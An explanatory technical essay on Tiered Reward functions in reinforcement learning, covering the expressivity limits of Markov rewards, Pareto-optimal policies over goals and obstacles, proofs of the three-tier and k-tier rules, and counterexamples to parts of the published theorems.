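# Tiered reward functions: Zhou and Littman on specifying preferred behavior

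## What a reward function can and cannot ask for

Tiered Reward is a rule for choosing rewards in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The rule applies to tasks in which the agent should reach good states and avoid bad ones. Zhou, Sowerby and Littman proposed it in *Specifying Behavior Preference with Tiered Reward Functions* in December 2022, and Zhou and colleagues presented a poster on it at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2024) revised it in *Tiered Reward*, which has Shreyas Sundara Raman as a fourth author and adds experiments on deep reinforcement learning (which uses neural networks). They presented that version at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Amherst, Massachusetts, in August 2024.

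An agent is guided only by numerical rewards, and it settles on whatever behavior collects the most. The designer therefore has to decide which behavior is desirable and then find rewards under which that behavior scores highest. Before 2022, research on finding such rewards, much of it co-authored by Michael Littman of Brown University, had produced a fair number of discouraging results.

### States, policies and value

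The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent picks an action, and the transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward assigns a number to each state, or to each step (a state, an action and the state that follows). Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards from the start state, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. The standard kind of reward is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state or step and not on earlier history.

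Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, describe a robot that has two actions in its start state. The bumpy action takes it through a bad state for one step (it knocks into a table, say) and then to the goal. The clean action takes it through an ordinary state to the goal, except that with probability p the robot slips into a different bad state and stays there forever. The designer wants to maximize the chance of reaching the goal without touching a bad state. The bumpy action always touches one, so the clean action is right for every p below 1.

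To see whether a reward can express this preference, let γ be 0.8, and let the reward be +1 at the goal, −r in bad states and 0 everywhere else. The bumpy action reaches the bad state after one step and the goal after two, so its value is 0.64 − 0.8r. The clean action reaches the goal with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it gets stuck and receives the penalty at every step forever, for a discounted total of 4r, so its value is 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr. If p is 0.1, the clean action is better for any r above 0.16. If p is 0.3, its value is 0.448 − 1.2r, which is below 0.64 − 0.8r for every positive r, and raising r widens the gap. The total penalty for getting stuck is five times the penalty for one bump, so once the chance of getting stuck reaches one in five, the clean action's expected penalty is at least as large as that of the bumpy action, which is certain to hit a bad state.

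Littman and colleagues conclude that at p = 0.3 no reward function creates the right incentive. This is slightly too strong. As they acknowledge in a footnote, r below −0.48 works, though it means rewarding the robot for bumping into things. Rewarding it for every step in an ordinary state can also work. But as long as bad states earn less reward than ordinary ones, this works only if wandering forever is worth more than reaching the goal. So no sensible designer would write any of the reward functions that work here.

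### Rewards as a programming language

Littman and colleagues treat this as a programming problem. The reward function is the program, the Markov decision process is the input, the policy is the output, and reinforcement learning runs the program. A good program should work on every input. In the robot example, a reward function with r = 0.2 works when p is 0.1 but fails when p is 0.3, although the task is the same.

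Zhou and Littman argue that rewards are an excellent way to control agents but a poor way to specify tasks across environments. Rewards work best when every outcome can be measured in one unit, such as money, time or energy. It is much harder to assign a value to a scuffed wall or a dropped fork. In practice, designers guess the values, train the agent, look at what it does and guess again, which somewhat defeats the purpose of using a machine that learns by itself.

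Littman and colleagues propose that designers specify tasks in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how events unfold, instead of writing rewards directly. Its operators include "always", "eventually" and "until". The robot's task becomes "no bad state until the goal", and the agent maximizes the probability that this statement comes true. However, tasks stated in plain temporal logic can't always be learned reliably. Suppose the task is to stay in a good state forever, and each of two actions keeps the agent there with a probability close to 1. If one probability is exactly 1 and the other is slightly lower, only the first action achieves the task, but no finite number of trials guarantees that the agent can tell them apart. Littman and colleagues therefore introduce a variant, geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), in which every operator has a constant chance of expiring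 at each step. This acts much like a discount factor and keeps the task learnable.

In the robot example, the GLTL formula makes the clean action best whatever the slip probability. It does this by adding a record to the state of whether the robot has already touched a bad state, so the first bump means failure and later bumps add nothing. This enlarges the state space, which Zhou and colleagues give as their reason for staying with ordinary rewards, since the logical languages can express more but often make planning and learning intractable. In the abstract of a November 2022 talk, *Programming Agents via Evaluative Feedback* (Littman, 2022), Littman still presents temporal logic as a way to state tasks, because traditional rewards can make behaviors hard to express.

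### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

The robot example covers one awkward task in one environment. Abel, Dabney, Littman and colleagues (2021) developed a general theory in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In their setup, a designer, Alice, chooses a task and then looks for a reward that conveys it to a learning agent, Bob. They define three kinds of task. A set of acceptable policies lists the policies Alice would accept, and all others are unacceptable. An ordering of policies ranks them in more detail and may leave some pairs unranked. An ordering of trajectories ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, so Alice can ask Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them are optimal from the start state and every other policy has a strictly lower value. It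 expresses an ordering if the policies' values, or the trajectories' discounted sums of reward, follow the ranking.

Their central counterexample has two states, left and right, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Alice accepts exactly the policies that take a different action in each state: a₁ on the left with a₂ on the right, or the reverse. The arithmetic is easiest if every action carries the agent to the other state. Say that action i pays xᵢ on the left and action j pays yⱼ on the right. Starting on the left, the policy that combines them has the value

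V(i, j) = (xᵢ + γyⱼ) / (1 − γ²).

It follows that V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2), whatever the rewards are. If both acceptable policies have the maximum value, the values of the two unacceptable ones must add up to twice that maximum. Neither can exceed the maximum, so both equal it, and all four policies are optimal. Abel and colleagues show that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor does not help either. A Markov reward cannot make the best action on the right depend on what the agent did on the left.

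A weaker requirement lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. A reward function can then express some tasks it otherwise could not. If Alice accepts every policy except taking a₂ in both states, no reward can give the three acceptable policies equal value without giving the fourth the same value, but rewarding a₁ more than a₂ in both states ranks the unacceptable policy last. The "different action in each state" task still cannot be expressed, because the values of its two acceptable policies have the same sum as the values of its two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both beat the unacceptable ones.

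Theorem 4.1 of the paper generalizes the point: for each of the three kinds of task, there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward expresses. Some cases are trivial, as when two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so no reward can separate them. Others are tasks that somebody might want, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid. In a plain-language summary under the same title, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) add "go all the way around the grid, clockwise or counterclockwise". Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the agent was already going, and its position alone does not show that.

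In Theorem 4.3, Abel and colleagues give a procedure for known finite environments that finds a reward expressing the task if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state and action. The transition probabilities fix those weights for each policy, so requiring one policy to beat another by at least ε gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under such inequalities, then finds the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, those rewards express the task.

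For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure only needs to compare against the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This avoids checking every unacceptable policy, of which there may be a huge number. The shortcut works because a series of one-state improvements can turn any worse policy into an optimal one, and that series must pass through one of these neighbors. However, the rewards must be free to take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that if Alice may use only 0 and 1, the corresponding problem for orderings of policies is NP-hard, so in practice nobody expects a fast general method.

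These results assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities, which is often not the case. If Alice has a finite list of candidate environments, she can combine their inequalities and look for one reward that satisfies them all. Theorem 4.7 shows that no such reward may exist, even when the task is expressible in each environment separately. The proof uses a start state that leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and a task of taking a₁ in A and a₂ in B. In one environment, a₁ stays put and a₂ switches states, so the acceptable behavior ends up in A, and a reward of +1 for A and −1 for B expresses it. In the other environment, the two actions swap effects, so the same behavior ends up in B and the signs of the rewards must be reversed.

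This result is weaker than it first looks, because the proof covers only rewards that depend on the state. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for other rewards, but they don't prove it. In their example, a reward of +1 for taking a₁ in A or a₂ in B, and 0 for anything else, works in both environments. The example also depends on stating the task as a list of actions whose effects then reverse. If Alice had said "end up in A", one reward would have worked in both environments. The tiered paper also uses only state-based rewards, but it defines its tasks in terms of states, so this example doesn't apply to them.

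To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point and used their procedure to check whether a reward could express each set. The default environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transition probabilities, with two policies in each set. They then varied six features in turn, including the number of states, the discount factor and the size of the set. In nearly all cases, some of the sets were inexpressible. The share that a reward could express fell as the sets grew larger, and fell most strikingly as the policies within a set became less alike. This is decent evidence that the counterexamples are not isolated cases. It gives little idea of how often a real designer would have a task that no reward can express, because a random list of policies is not much like anything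 a person would ask for. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may be specific to their environments.

A second experiment used a deliberately chosen task in a textbook grid of four by three cells, with a fire, a goal and a 35 percent chance of slipping sideways on each move. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under them, an agent next to the fire takes a safe sideways action and waits for a slip to carry it along. With the reward from the linear program, Q-learning (a standard learning algorithm) found one of these policies. With the ordinary reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended up slightly off, because that reward makes somewhat different policies optimal. Neither reward is wrong, but this difference is hard to guess from the numbers.

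### The puddle world

Zhou and colleagues add an example with a natural task. The agent has to cross a ten-by-ten grid to a goal without stepping in any puddles, and a dry route exists. Each move succeeds with some probability and otherwise slips sideways. Citing 2015 work by Littman, they report that when the success probability is below 0.87, no state-based reward makes the agent take the dry route.

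Zhou and Littman list what happens instead, with a reward of −1 per step and 0 at the goal. With no penalty for puddles, the agent ignores them and heads for the goal as directly as it can. With a penalty of 35, it walks through the first strip of puddles and takes the dry passage at the top. With a penalty of 70, it stays in the left corner. No setting of the penalty produces the intended walk. The problem resembles that of the slipping robot. The reward can only penalize the expected number of visits to puddles, and on slippery ground a careful walker makes some of those too.

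### Where the theory stands

The 2021 results did not establish exactly which tasks a reward can express. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) answered this for goals expressed as preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms, provided that the discount factor may vary from step to step. The hypothesis in the title, due to the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

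Four of the axioms are the classical ones of expected-utility theory. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between every pair of options, and transitivity rules out cycles. Independence requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option. Continuity requires that some gamble between the best and worst of three options be exactly as good as the middle one. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is new. If the same step comes before two possible futures, the preference between them may weaken by that step's discount factor but may not reverse.

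The two-state task breaks the fifth axiom, because an agent that took a₁ on the left should prefer a₂ on the right, and one that took a₂ should prefer a₁. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel and others handles this case by adding states, much like the memory in GLTL. Goals with a hard limit, such as "collect as much as possible while keeping expected damage under a ceiling", can violate independence and continuity. Rewards made of several numbers per step can express more than a single number can, but this also means giving up at least one axiom.

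The most recent treatment, Abel and Ho's *The syntax and semantics of goals* (September 2026), is more of a research program than a result. Abel and Ho borrow a distinction from linguistics, treating rewards as the syntax of a goal and the preferences over policies that they produce as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions can mean the same thing if they rank policies identically. They compare about a dozen ways of writing down goals by what each can express and how well it suits fast computation. In their table, temporal logic, average reward and constrained goals all express more than Markov reward does. They leave open which axioms a theory of goals should adopt and whether it should start from rewards or preferences. In their informal version of Theorem 4.1, every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no reward function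 can express, but the 2021 paper proves only that some environments have one. The stronger version fails in an environment with a single state, where a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set.

The tiered papers avoid these problems by setting a weaker requirement. Abel and colleagues require a reward to make every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy worse. In the revised paper, Zhou and colleagues require only that the optimal policy belong to the acceptable set. Under that standard the two-state task is easy, because the designer can reward a₁ on the left and a₂ on the right and ignore the other acceptable policy. Their version is hard because the designer has to choose the rewards without knowing the transition probabilities. Their acceptable set consists of the policies that no other policy beats both at reaching goals and at avoiding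 obstacles, and the spacing between the reward levels guarantees that the optimal policy is one of these. Such policies also exist in the puddle world at any success probability, although the agent can leave the puddles, unlike the obstacles in their main theorem.

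## The three-tier rule and its proof

Zhou and colleagues sort the states of an environment into three tiers. Goals are states the agent should reach, obstacles are states it should avoid, and background states are all the others. Goals and obstacles are absorbing, meaning that the agent cannot leave one after entering it. A run that starts in a background state therefore either ends at a goal or an obstacle, or stays in background states forever.

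If nothing in the environment is random, runs are easy to rank. In the 2022 version, Zhou and colleagues rank reaching a goal above wandering forever, and wandering forever above hitting an obstacle. They want the agent to reach goals as early as possible and, if it must hit an obstacle, to do so as late as possible. Two runs are equally good if they end the same way at the same step.

With randomness, a policy produces a mixture of runs, and mixtures can be hard to compare. For example, it may be unclear whether a 5 percent better chance of reaching the goal is worth an 8 percent higher risk of hitting an obstacle. Zhou and colleagues think such questions have no universal answer, and that it is too much to ask a designer to specify an exchange rate for every possible tradeoff. Even with a full list of these rates, a designer who didn't know the transition probabilities might not find a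 reward function that matches it. Zhou and colleagues therefore rank only the clear cases and are indifferent about the rest.

### Dominance

Let P_goal(t) be the probability that a policy has reached a goal by step t, and P_obs(t) the probability that it has hit an obstacle by then. Policy A dominates policy B if A's P_goal(t) is at least as high as B's and its P_obs(t) is at most as high at every step, and the policies differ in at least one of these probabilities at some step. Zhou and colleagues accept the Pareto-optimal policies, which are those that no other policy dominates.

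Their example is the four-by-three grid from Abel and colleagues' second experiment, which comes from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In this version, lava replaces the fire and the floor is less slippery. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The policy "always go right" is slightly more likely to reach the goal than "always go left", but also more likely to end in the lava, so neither dominates the other. A more sensible policy, which Zhou and colleagues call R, heads for the goal from any position. R dominates "always go right" but not "always go left", which has a lower risk of lava.

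It is therefore more accurate to call such policies incomparable than indifferent. Neither "always right" nor "always left" is better than the other, and the same is true of "always left" and R, yet R is better than "always right". If this were ordinary indifference, R and "always right" would also be equally good. A policy can be incomparable with a good one and still be unacceptable. "Always left" is incomparable with R, but it is not Pareto-optimal either, because a policy called G dominates it.

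### The rule

A designer who uses only three reward values, one per tier, has to choose r_obs for obstacles, r_background for background states and r_goal for goals. The choice is a Tiered Reward if

r_obs < r_background / (1 − γ) < r_goal.

The middle term is the background value, written c below. It is the discounted return from staying in background states forever, since 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ). Reaching a goal must be worth more than c, and hitting an obstacle must be worth less. Theorem 5.3 of the revised paper states that every optimal policy under any such reward is Pareto-optimal, whatever the transition probabilities. The designer still needs to know each state's tier and the discount factor.

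### The proof

The argument is short if one keeps c in view. Suppose a run reaches a goal at step t. The agent collects the background reward at each of the t steps before that, and these rewards add up to c(1 − γ^t). It then collects the goal reward once, with discount γ^t. The total is

c + (r_goal − c)γ^t.

In the same way, a run that hits an obstacle at step t returns c − (c − r_obs)γ^t, and a run that never ends returns c. Averaging over all the runs that a policy can produce gives its value:

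V = c + (r_goal − c)·E[γ^T_goal] − (c − r_obs)·E[γ^T_obs].

T_goal and T_obs are the arrival times at a goal and at an obstacle, E is the average over runs, and an arrival that never happens contributes zero. The rule makes both weights, r_goal − c and c − r_obs, positive. The agent therefore gains from reaching a goal and loses from reaching an obstacle, and both effects are larger the earlier it arrives.

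It remains to connect this with dominance, which concerns probabilities at each step. A run that arrives at step t counts toward P_goal at step t and at every later step, and the discounted sum of those steps is γ^t/(1 − γ). Hence

E[γ^T_goal] = (1 − γ)·[P_goal(0) + γP_goal(1) + γ²P_goal(2) + …],

and likewise for obstacles. If A dominates B, every term in A's sum for goals is at least as large as B's, every term in its sum for obstacles is at most as large, and at least one term differs. With positive weights, A has a strictly higher value. But no policy has a higher value than an optimal one, so no policy can dominate an optimal one.

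This proof is a rewritten version of the published one, which is by contradiction. Zhou and colleagues suppose that some policy dominates the optimal one. They show that the return from reaching a goal falls with every step of delay, while the return from hitting an obstacle rises, and they rearrange the sums to find that the dominating policy has a higher return. Their formula for the value omits runs that never end, but the rearrangement also drops a limiting term that is equal and opposite to this omission, so the final inequality is correct.

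The theorem also fills a small gap in Zhou and colleagues' argument that Pareto-optimal policies always exist. They say this is because there are finitely many policies, but their definition of a policy allows random choices, which makes the number infinite. In a finite environment, some policy always maximizes discounted reward, and under a Tiered Reward that policy is Pareto-optimal, so at least one Pareto-optimal policy exists.

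### Three rewards on the grid

The obvious way to choose rewards is to give lava the lowest value, background a middle value and the goal the highest. Zhou and colleagues try three such reward functions on the grid, with γ = 0.9. They use the letters R, G and B for both the reward functions and the resulting policies. The last three columns follow from the formula for V.

| Reward | Lava | Background | Goal | Background value c | Weight on reaching the goal | Weight on avoiding lava |
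|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | −1 | −0.1 | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| G | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | −1 | −0.9 | 0 | −9 | 9 | −8 |

G satisfies the rule, so the theorem guarantees that its policy is Pareto-optimal. B's policy is not, since both R and G dominate it. Zhou and colleagues explain that B does little to encourage reaching the goal and is not very good at avoiding lava either. The weights suggest that B actually encourages the agent to enter lava. Each step of wandering incurs a penalty of 0.9, while entering lava incurs a single penalty of 1 and stops the others. Under B, the agent would rather step into lava now than be certain of reaching the goal two steps later.

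R sits exactly on the boundary. Lava is neither better nor worse than wandering forever, so only how soon the agent reaches the goal matters. The theorem does not cover this case, though R's policy is Pareto-optimal on this grid. Because the weight on avoiding lava is zero, an optimal policy can be dominated only by a policy with the same value, so R is safe wherever the optimal policy is unique. R is less safe if the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.99, the same three numbers give a background value of −10 and a weight of −9 on avoiding lava, so the penalty of 0.1 per step adds up over the longer horizon and makes lava better than wandering forever.

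The opposite mistake is to set the background reward too high. With γ = 0.9, a background reward of +0.2 at every step has a total discounted value of 2, so an agent with a goal reward of 1 does best to avoid the goal.

Zhou and colleagues also drew 1,000 random rewards that ranked lava lowest and the goal highest, with background in between, and 90.5 percent of them led to dominated policies. In the caption to their plot, they describe this as the share of the policy space that is dominated, but it is the share of the policies that these rewards produced. The percentage depends on γ and on how the numbers are drawn. It is not very surprising, though, because if three numbers are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and sorted, only about 8 percent of the triples obey the rule at γ = 0.9. The middle number has to be within 0.1 of zero. Breaking the rule does not always produce a dominated policy,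 but on this grid it evidently often does.

### Rewards that arrive once

All of this depends on a detail of bookkeeping. In the proof, the agent collects the goal or obstacle reward once, on arrival, and nothing afterwards. That matches the common practice of ending an episode when the agent reaches an absorbing state. One could also let the agent stay there and collect the same reward at every step forever, like the stuck robot in the GLTL example. The value is then

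V = c + [(r_goal − r_background)·E[γ^T_goal] − (r_background − r_obs)·E[γ^T_obs]] / (1 − γ).

Both weights are now positive whenever the rewards are in the plain order, so the plain order is enough. Reward B becomes reasonable, with a weight of 9 on reaching the goal and 1 on avoiding lava. The other convention needs the stricter rule because there a reward received only once is weighed against an endless stream of background rewards. Since the paper's definition of tiers also requires the plain order, a Tiered Reward works under either convention.

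### What the numbers still decide

The rule fixes the signs of the two weights but not their sizes. Suppose an agent can either stay put or make a move that reaches a goal with probability 0.9 and an obstacle with probability 0.1. If the background reward is 0 and the goal reward is 1, staying is worth 0. With an obstacle reward of −5, moving is worth γ(0.9 − 0.5), which is positive, so the agent moves. With −10, moving is worth γ(0.9 − 1), which is negative, so the agent stays put forever.

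Both rewards obey the rule, and both policies are Pareto-optimal, since moving is better for reaching the goal and staying is better for avoiding the obstacle. A designer who wanted a useful agent would presumably prefer one policy to the other. The theorem rules out policies that are worse on both counts, but the designer still implicitly trades one count against the other by choosing −5 or −10.

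In fact that choice is the only one left. Dividing V through by the weight on goals leaves a single number that matters for behavior, the ratio

k = (c − r_obs) / (r_goal − c).

Under reward G, one discounted arrival at an obstacle offsets two discounted arrivals at goals. Rewards of −3 for lava, −0.1 for background and 0 for the goal give the same exchange rate at γ = 0.9, so they rank all policies identically to G. In Abel and Ho's terms, the two rewards have the same meaning.

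The discount factor also determines how the agent trades the probability of reaching the goal against speed. At γ = 0.9, a certain arrival after ten steps contributes 0.35, while a 50% chance of arriving after two steps contributes 0.41. If the alternative to arriving is harmless wandering, the agent chooses the 50% chance. Neither policy dominates the other, so this choice is also consistent with the theorem.

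A three-tier reward cannot make every reasonable trade-off optimal, whatever numbers the designer picks. Suppose the agent also has a timid move, which reaches the goal with probability 0.4, the obstacle with probability 0.06, and otherwise a harmless dead end. No policy dominates the timid one, because staying never reaches the goal and any use of the bolder move raises the eventual risk of the obstacle. Yet the timid move is never optimal. The bolder move has the highest value when k is below 9, and staying does when k is above 9. At k = 9 those two tie at zero, and the timid move is worth less.

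### The link to the expressivity results

Theorem 5.3 requires only that an optimal policy be one of the acceptable ones, the easier target described earlier. It therefore avoids the results of Abel and colleagues on tasks that no single Markov reward can express, in one environment or across several, and is not a consequence of them. Acceptability here also depends on outcomes, so the set of acceptable policies changes with the transition probabilities.

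Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that expressivity is a rather trivial question if a task is just one desired policy, because every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. Theorem 5.3 is still not trivial, because the designer does not know in advance which policies are Pareto-optimal.

Skalse and Abate prefer to define a task as a ranking of all policies. In complex environments an agent rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies the agent might find instead. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) uses the same standard to compare 17 ways to specify objectives.

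The proof of Theorem 5.3 shows more than the theorem states. Whenever one policy dominates another, a Tiered Reward gives the dominating policy a strictly higher value, whether or not either policy is optimal. Dominance leaves many pairs of policies unranked, but Abel and colleagues allow this in their orderings. Every three-tier Tiered Reward therefore expresses the dominance ordering, in their sense, in every environment.

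However, the rule does not place every Pareto-optimal policy above every dominated one. If the agent with the two options also had a careless move that reached the goal with probability 0.88 and the obstacle with probability 0.12, the original move would dominate it. With an obstacle reward of −5, the careless move would still be worth 0.28γ, more than the Pareto-optimal policy of staying put. An agent that stopped learning too early could settle on the careless move. An obstacle reward of −8 would place staying put above it, but choosing that number requires knowing the probabilities, and the rule is meant to work without them.

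Skalse and Abate also show why a single reward offers so little choice of trade-offs. They consider an agent that has several separate rewards and ranks policies by their expected totals. In Theorem 1, they prove that one Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if it orders policies by a weighted sum of those totals. Reaching goals and avoiding obstacles are two such rewards, and V is a weighted sum of them, so a Tiered Reward already combines them in the only way a single reward can. Except in degenerate cases, no single reward can rank policies by their worse score, maximize one score subject to a minimum on the other, or use one score only to break ties in the other.

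Many people would want to put one score first when a hazard is serious. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) state this idea as an axiom called Safety First, under which raising the chance of the unsafe outcome from zero to any positive number, however small, outweighs every possible gain elsewhere. This violates the continuity axiom of expected-utility theory, and they show that it requires a reward of two numbers, with the safety number compared first. A Tiered Reward cannot imitate this in all environments. Even with an obstacle reward of −1,000, the agent that can stay or move will move once the chance of hitting the obstacle drops below about 0.1 percent.

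In a single known environment, a large enough penalty may make the agent avoid unsafe states. *ROSARL* (2023) gives a bound on the penalty that makes optimal policies minimize the probability of reaching an unsafe absorbing state. The bound depends on the environment's diameter, a measure of how long it takes to move through it, and on how much the agent's choice of policy affects its chance of reaching a safe goal.

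## More than three tiers

In tasks with several stages, an agent may need to pick up a key before it can open a door and reach the goal, but a three-tier reward gives states with the key the same value as states without it. Zhou and colleagues therefore extend their rule to any number of tiers, numbered from 1 (the worst) to k (the goal), so that each subgoal can have its own tier. Three tiers would still work for such tasks, but the researchers expect the extra information to speed up learning.

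An earlier paper, *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021), gives some support for this. It studies value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly updates its estimate of every state's value. If only the goal gives a reward, the effect on these estimates spreads backward one step per update, so the number of updates needed equals the distance from start to goal. If subgoals on the way also give rewards, the number depends on the longest gap between them. In one small maze, adding these rewards cuts the number of updates from 8 to 3.

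Their Pacman experiment shows that adding rewards can help or hurt. With rewards only for winning and losing, the agent won 0.1 percent of games after 500 training games. Adding +1 for each food pellet raised this to 33 percent. Also adding +1 for each step survived lowered it to 1.9 percent, because the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost. It could collect the survival reward for as long as it stayed alive, whereas it could eat each pellet only once.

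### The general rule

Under the rule for k tiers, no reward may be above zero, and each tier below the goal must satisfy

r_i < r_(i+1) / (1 − γ).

One step in a tier carries a larger penalty than staying forever in the tier above. The goal tier must be absorbing, but the agent may be able to leave any other tier, including the worst.

In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues set the goal reward to 0 and compute the others downward from it: r_i = r_(i+1)/(1 − γ) − δ, where the small constant δ keeps the inequality strict. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six tiers get these rewards:

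| Tier | Reward per step | Value of staying forever |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (goal) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.1 | −11 |
| 3 | −11.1 | −111 |
| 2 | −111.1 | −1,111 |
| 1 | −1,111.1 | −11,111 |

Each reward is slightly below the value of staying forever in the tier one row above. The numbers grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ) per tier, which is 10 here, 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Ranges this wide cause numerical problems in deep reinforcement learning.

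The rule is stricter than the one for three tiers. Reward G on the lava grid satisfies the three-tier rule but breaks this one, because its goal reward is positive. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Pareto-optimality doesn't require rewards at or below zero. They include the restriction partly because penalties encourage an agent to try actions it hasn't tried. The restriction also means that an agent can't gain reward by lingering at a subgoal, as the Pacman agent did by surviving, because every step before the goal is penalized.

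### Does the agent climb without falling back?

Zhou and colleagues argue that the rule produces a "ratchet-like policy", which moves to higher tiers as fast as possible and does not drop to lower ones. Suppose the agent is in tier i. They regroup the tiers around it, counting everything below as obstacles, tier i as background and everything above as goals. The k-tier rule implies

r_(i−1) < r_i / (1 − γ) < r_(i+1),

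which is the three-tier rule for the regrouped problem. They then apply the three-tier theorem.

The theorem assumes absorbing goals and obstacles, but here the agent continues after it changes tier, and later rewards can alter the comparison.

This does no harm for lower tiers. No reward is above zero, so entering tier i−1 is worth at most r_(i−1), whatever happens afterwards. Staying in tier i forever is worth more, so an agent that can do that will never take a step that is certain to lead to a lower tier.

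That is not always what a designer would want. Take three tiers with rewards of 0, −1 and −11, and let γ be 0.9. Suppose the agent is in a −1 state and the only route to the goal crosses a single −11 state. Going is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−11) = −10.9, while staying is worth −10, so the agent never goes. Any other rewards that obey the rule give the same result. If the −11 state is only a shallow puddle, the designer would probably want the agent to cross it.

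The agent may still accept a risk of falling to a lower tier, and how much risk it accepts depends on what happens after the fall. Suppose a move from the −1 state leads to the goal with probability 1 − p and to the −11 state with probability p. If the agent can get from the −11 state to the goal in one step, the move is worth −1 − 9.9p, which beats staying for any p below about 0.91. If it can never leave the −11 state, the move is worth −1 − 99p, which beats staying only for p below about 0.09.

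The upward half of the argument has a more serious problem. It requires entering tier i+1 to be worth *at least* r_(i+1), but entering that tier is worth *at most* r_(i+1), and may be worth less because a higher tier can lead to terrible states.

For an example, add a fourth tier with a reward of −111. The agent is in a −11 state, where it can stay. The only way up leads through one −1 state, then two −111 states, then to the goal, and the agent cannot stop or turn back on the way. Going is worth

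−11 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × (−111) + 0.729 × (−111) ≈ −182.7,

while staying is worth −110. The agent stays, although the regrouping argument implies that it should move up at once. With only one −111 state on the route, going would be worth about −101.8 and the agent would go. With two, no choice of rewards within the rule makes it go if γ is above about 0.62.

Both halves hold if every move has a certain outcome and the agent can always keep the tier it has reached. The agent then gains more by leaving a −11 state one step earlier than it could lose by staying at −1 forever. Some tasks, such as Flag Grid, one of Zhou and colleagues' test environments, come close to meeting these conditions. In Flag Grid, the agent collects four flags in order, and its tier depends on how many it holds. Its moves are partly random, but it never loses a flag, so its tier never drops.

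### Theorem 5.5 and the time spent in each tier

Theorem 5.5, the formal result for k tiers, compares policies by a running total for each tier. In the statement, a tier's total adds up the probabilities of being in that tier *for the first time* at each step. The theorem states that no other policy can do at least as well as an optimal policy at every step, meaning that its total so far is no higher for the bottom tier and no lower for each of the other tiers. In the proof, Zhou and colleagues write a policy's value as a sum of these probabilities times the rewards, and they use the fact that the probabilities for all tiers add up to 1 at each step. Both claims are correct for the probability of being in a tier at a given time, but not for first visits. The 2022 version of the paper has the same mismatch.

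The theorem is false for first visits. In a counterexample with the earlier rewards of 0, −1 and −11 and γ = 0.9, the agent starts in a −11 state and has two routes to the goal. The rough route passes through a −1 state and then another −11 state, and arrives at step 3. The smooth route passes through three −1 states and arrives at step 4. The rough route is worth about −20.8 and the smooth one about −13.4, so the smooth route is optimal. Yet the rough route reaches the goal tier sooner, and both routes first visit each of the other tiers at the same time. The rough route therefore meets conditions that the theorem rules out for any policy.

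For time spent in each tier, the theorem is correct after a small repair. Let N_d(t) be the expected number of steps that a policy has spent in tier d up to step t, and let ΔN_d(t) be the other policy's figure minus the optimal policy's. The difference in value is

ΔV = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Σ_d r_d · ΔN_d(t).

Both policies have had the same number of steps by time t, so the differences ΔN_d(t) add up to zero across tiers. Subtracting r_1 from every reward therefore changes nothing:

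ΔV = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Σ_(d≥2) (r_d − r_1) · ΔN_d(t).

If the other policy spends at least as much time in every tier above the bottom, no term in ΔV is negative. If it also spends more time in any of these tiers, ΔV is positive, which is impossible because the first policy was optimal. The claim needs to be corrected to require a difference in at least one of these tiers. Otherwise, the optimal policy is itself a counterexample, since it spends as much time in each tier as itself.

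This argument depends only on r_1 being the lowest reward, not on the exponential spacing or the order of the other tiers. A reward of −1 in the bottom tier and 0 everywhere else would also satisfy the theorem, but it would give the agent no reason to prefer the goal to a subgoal.

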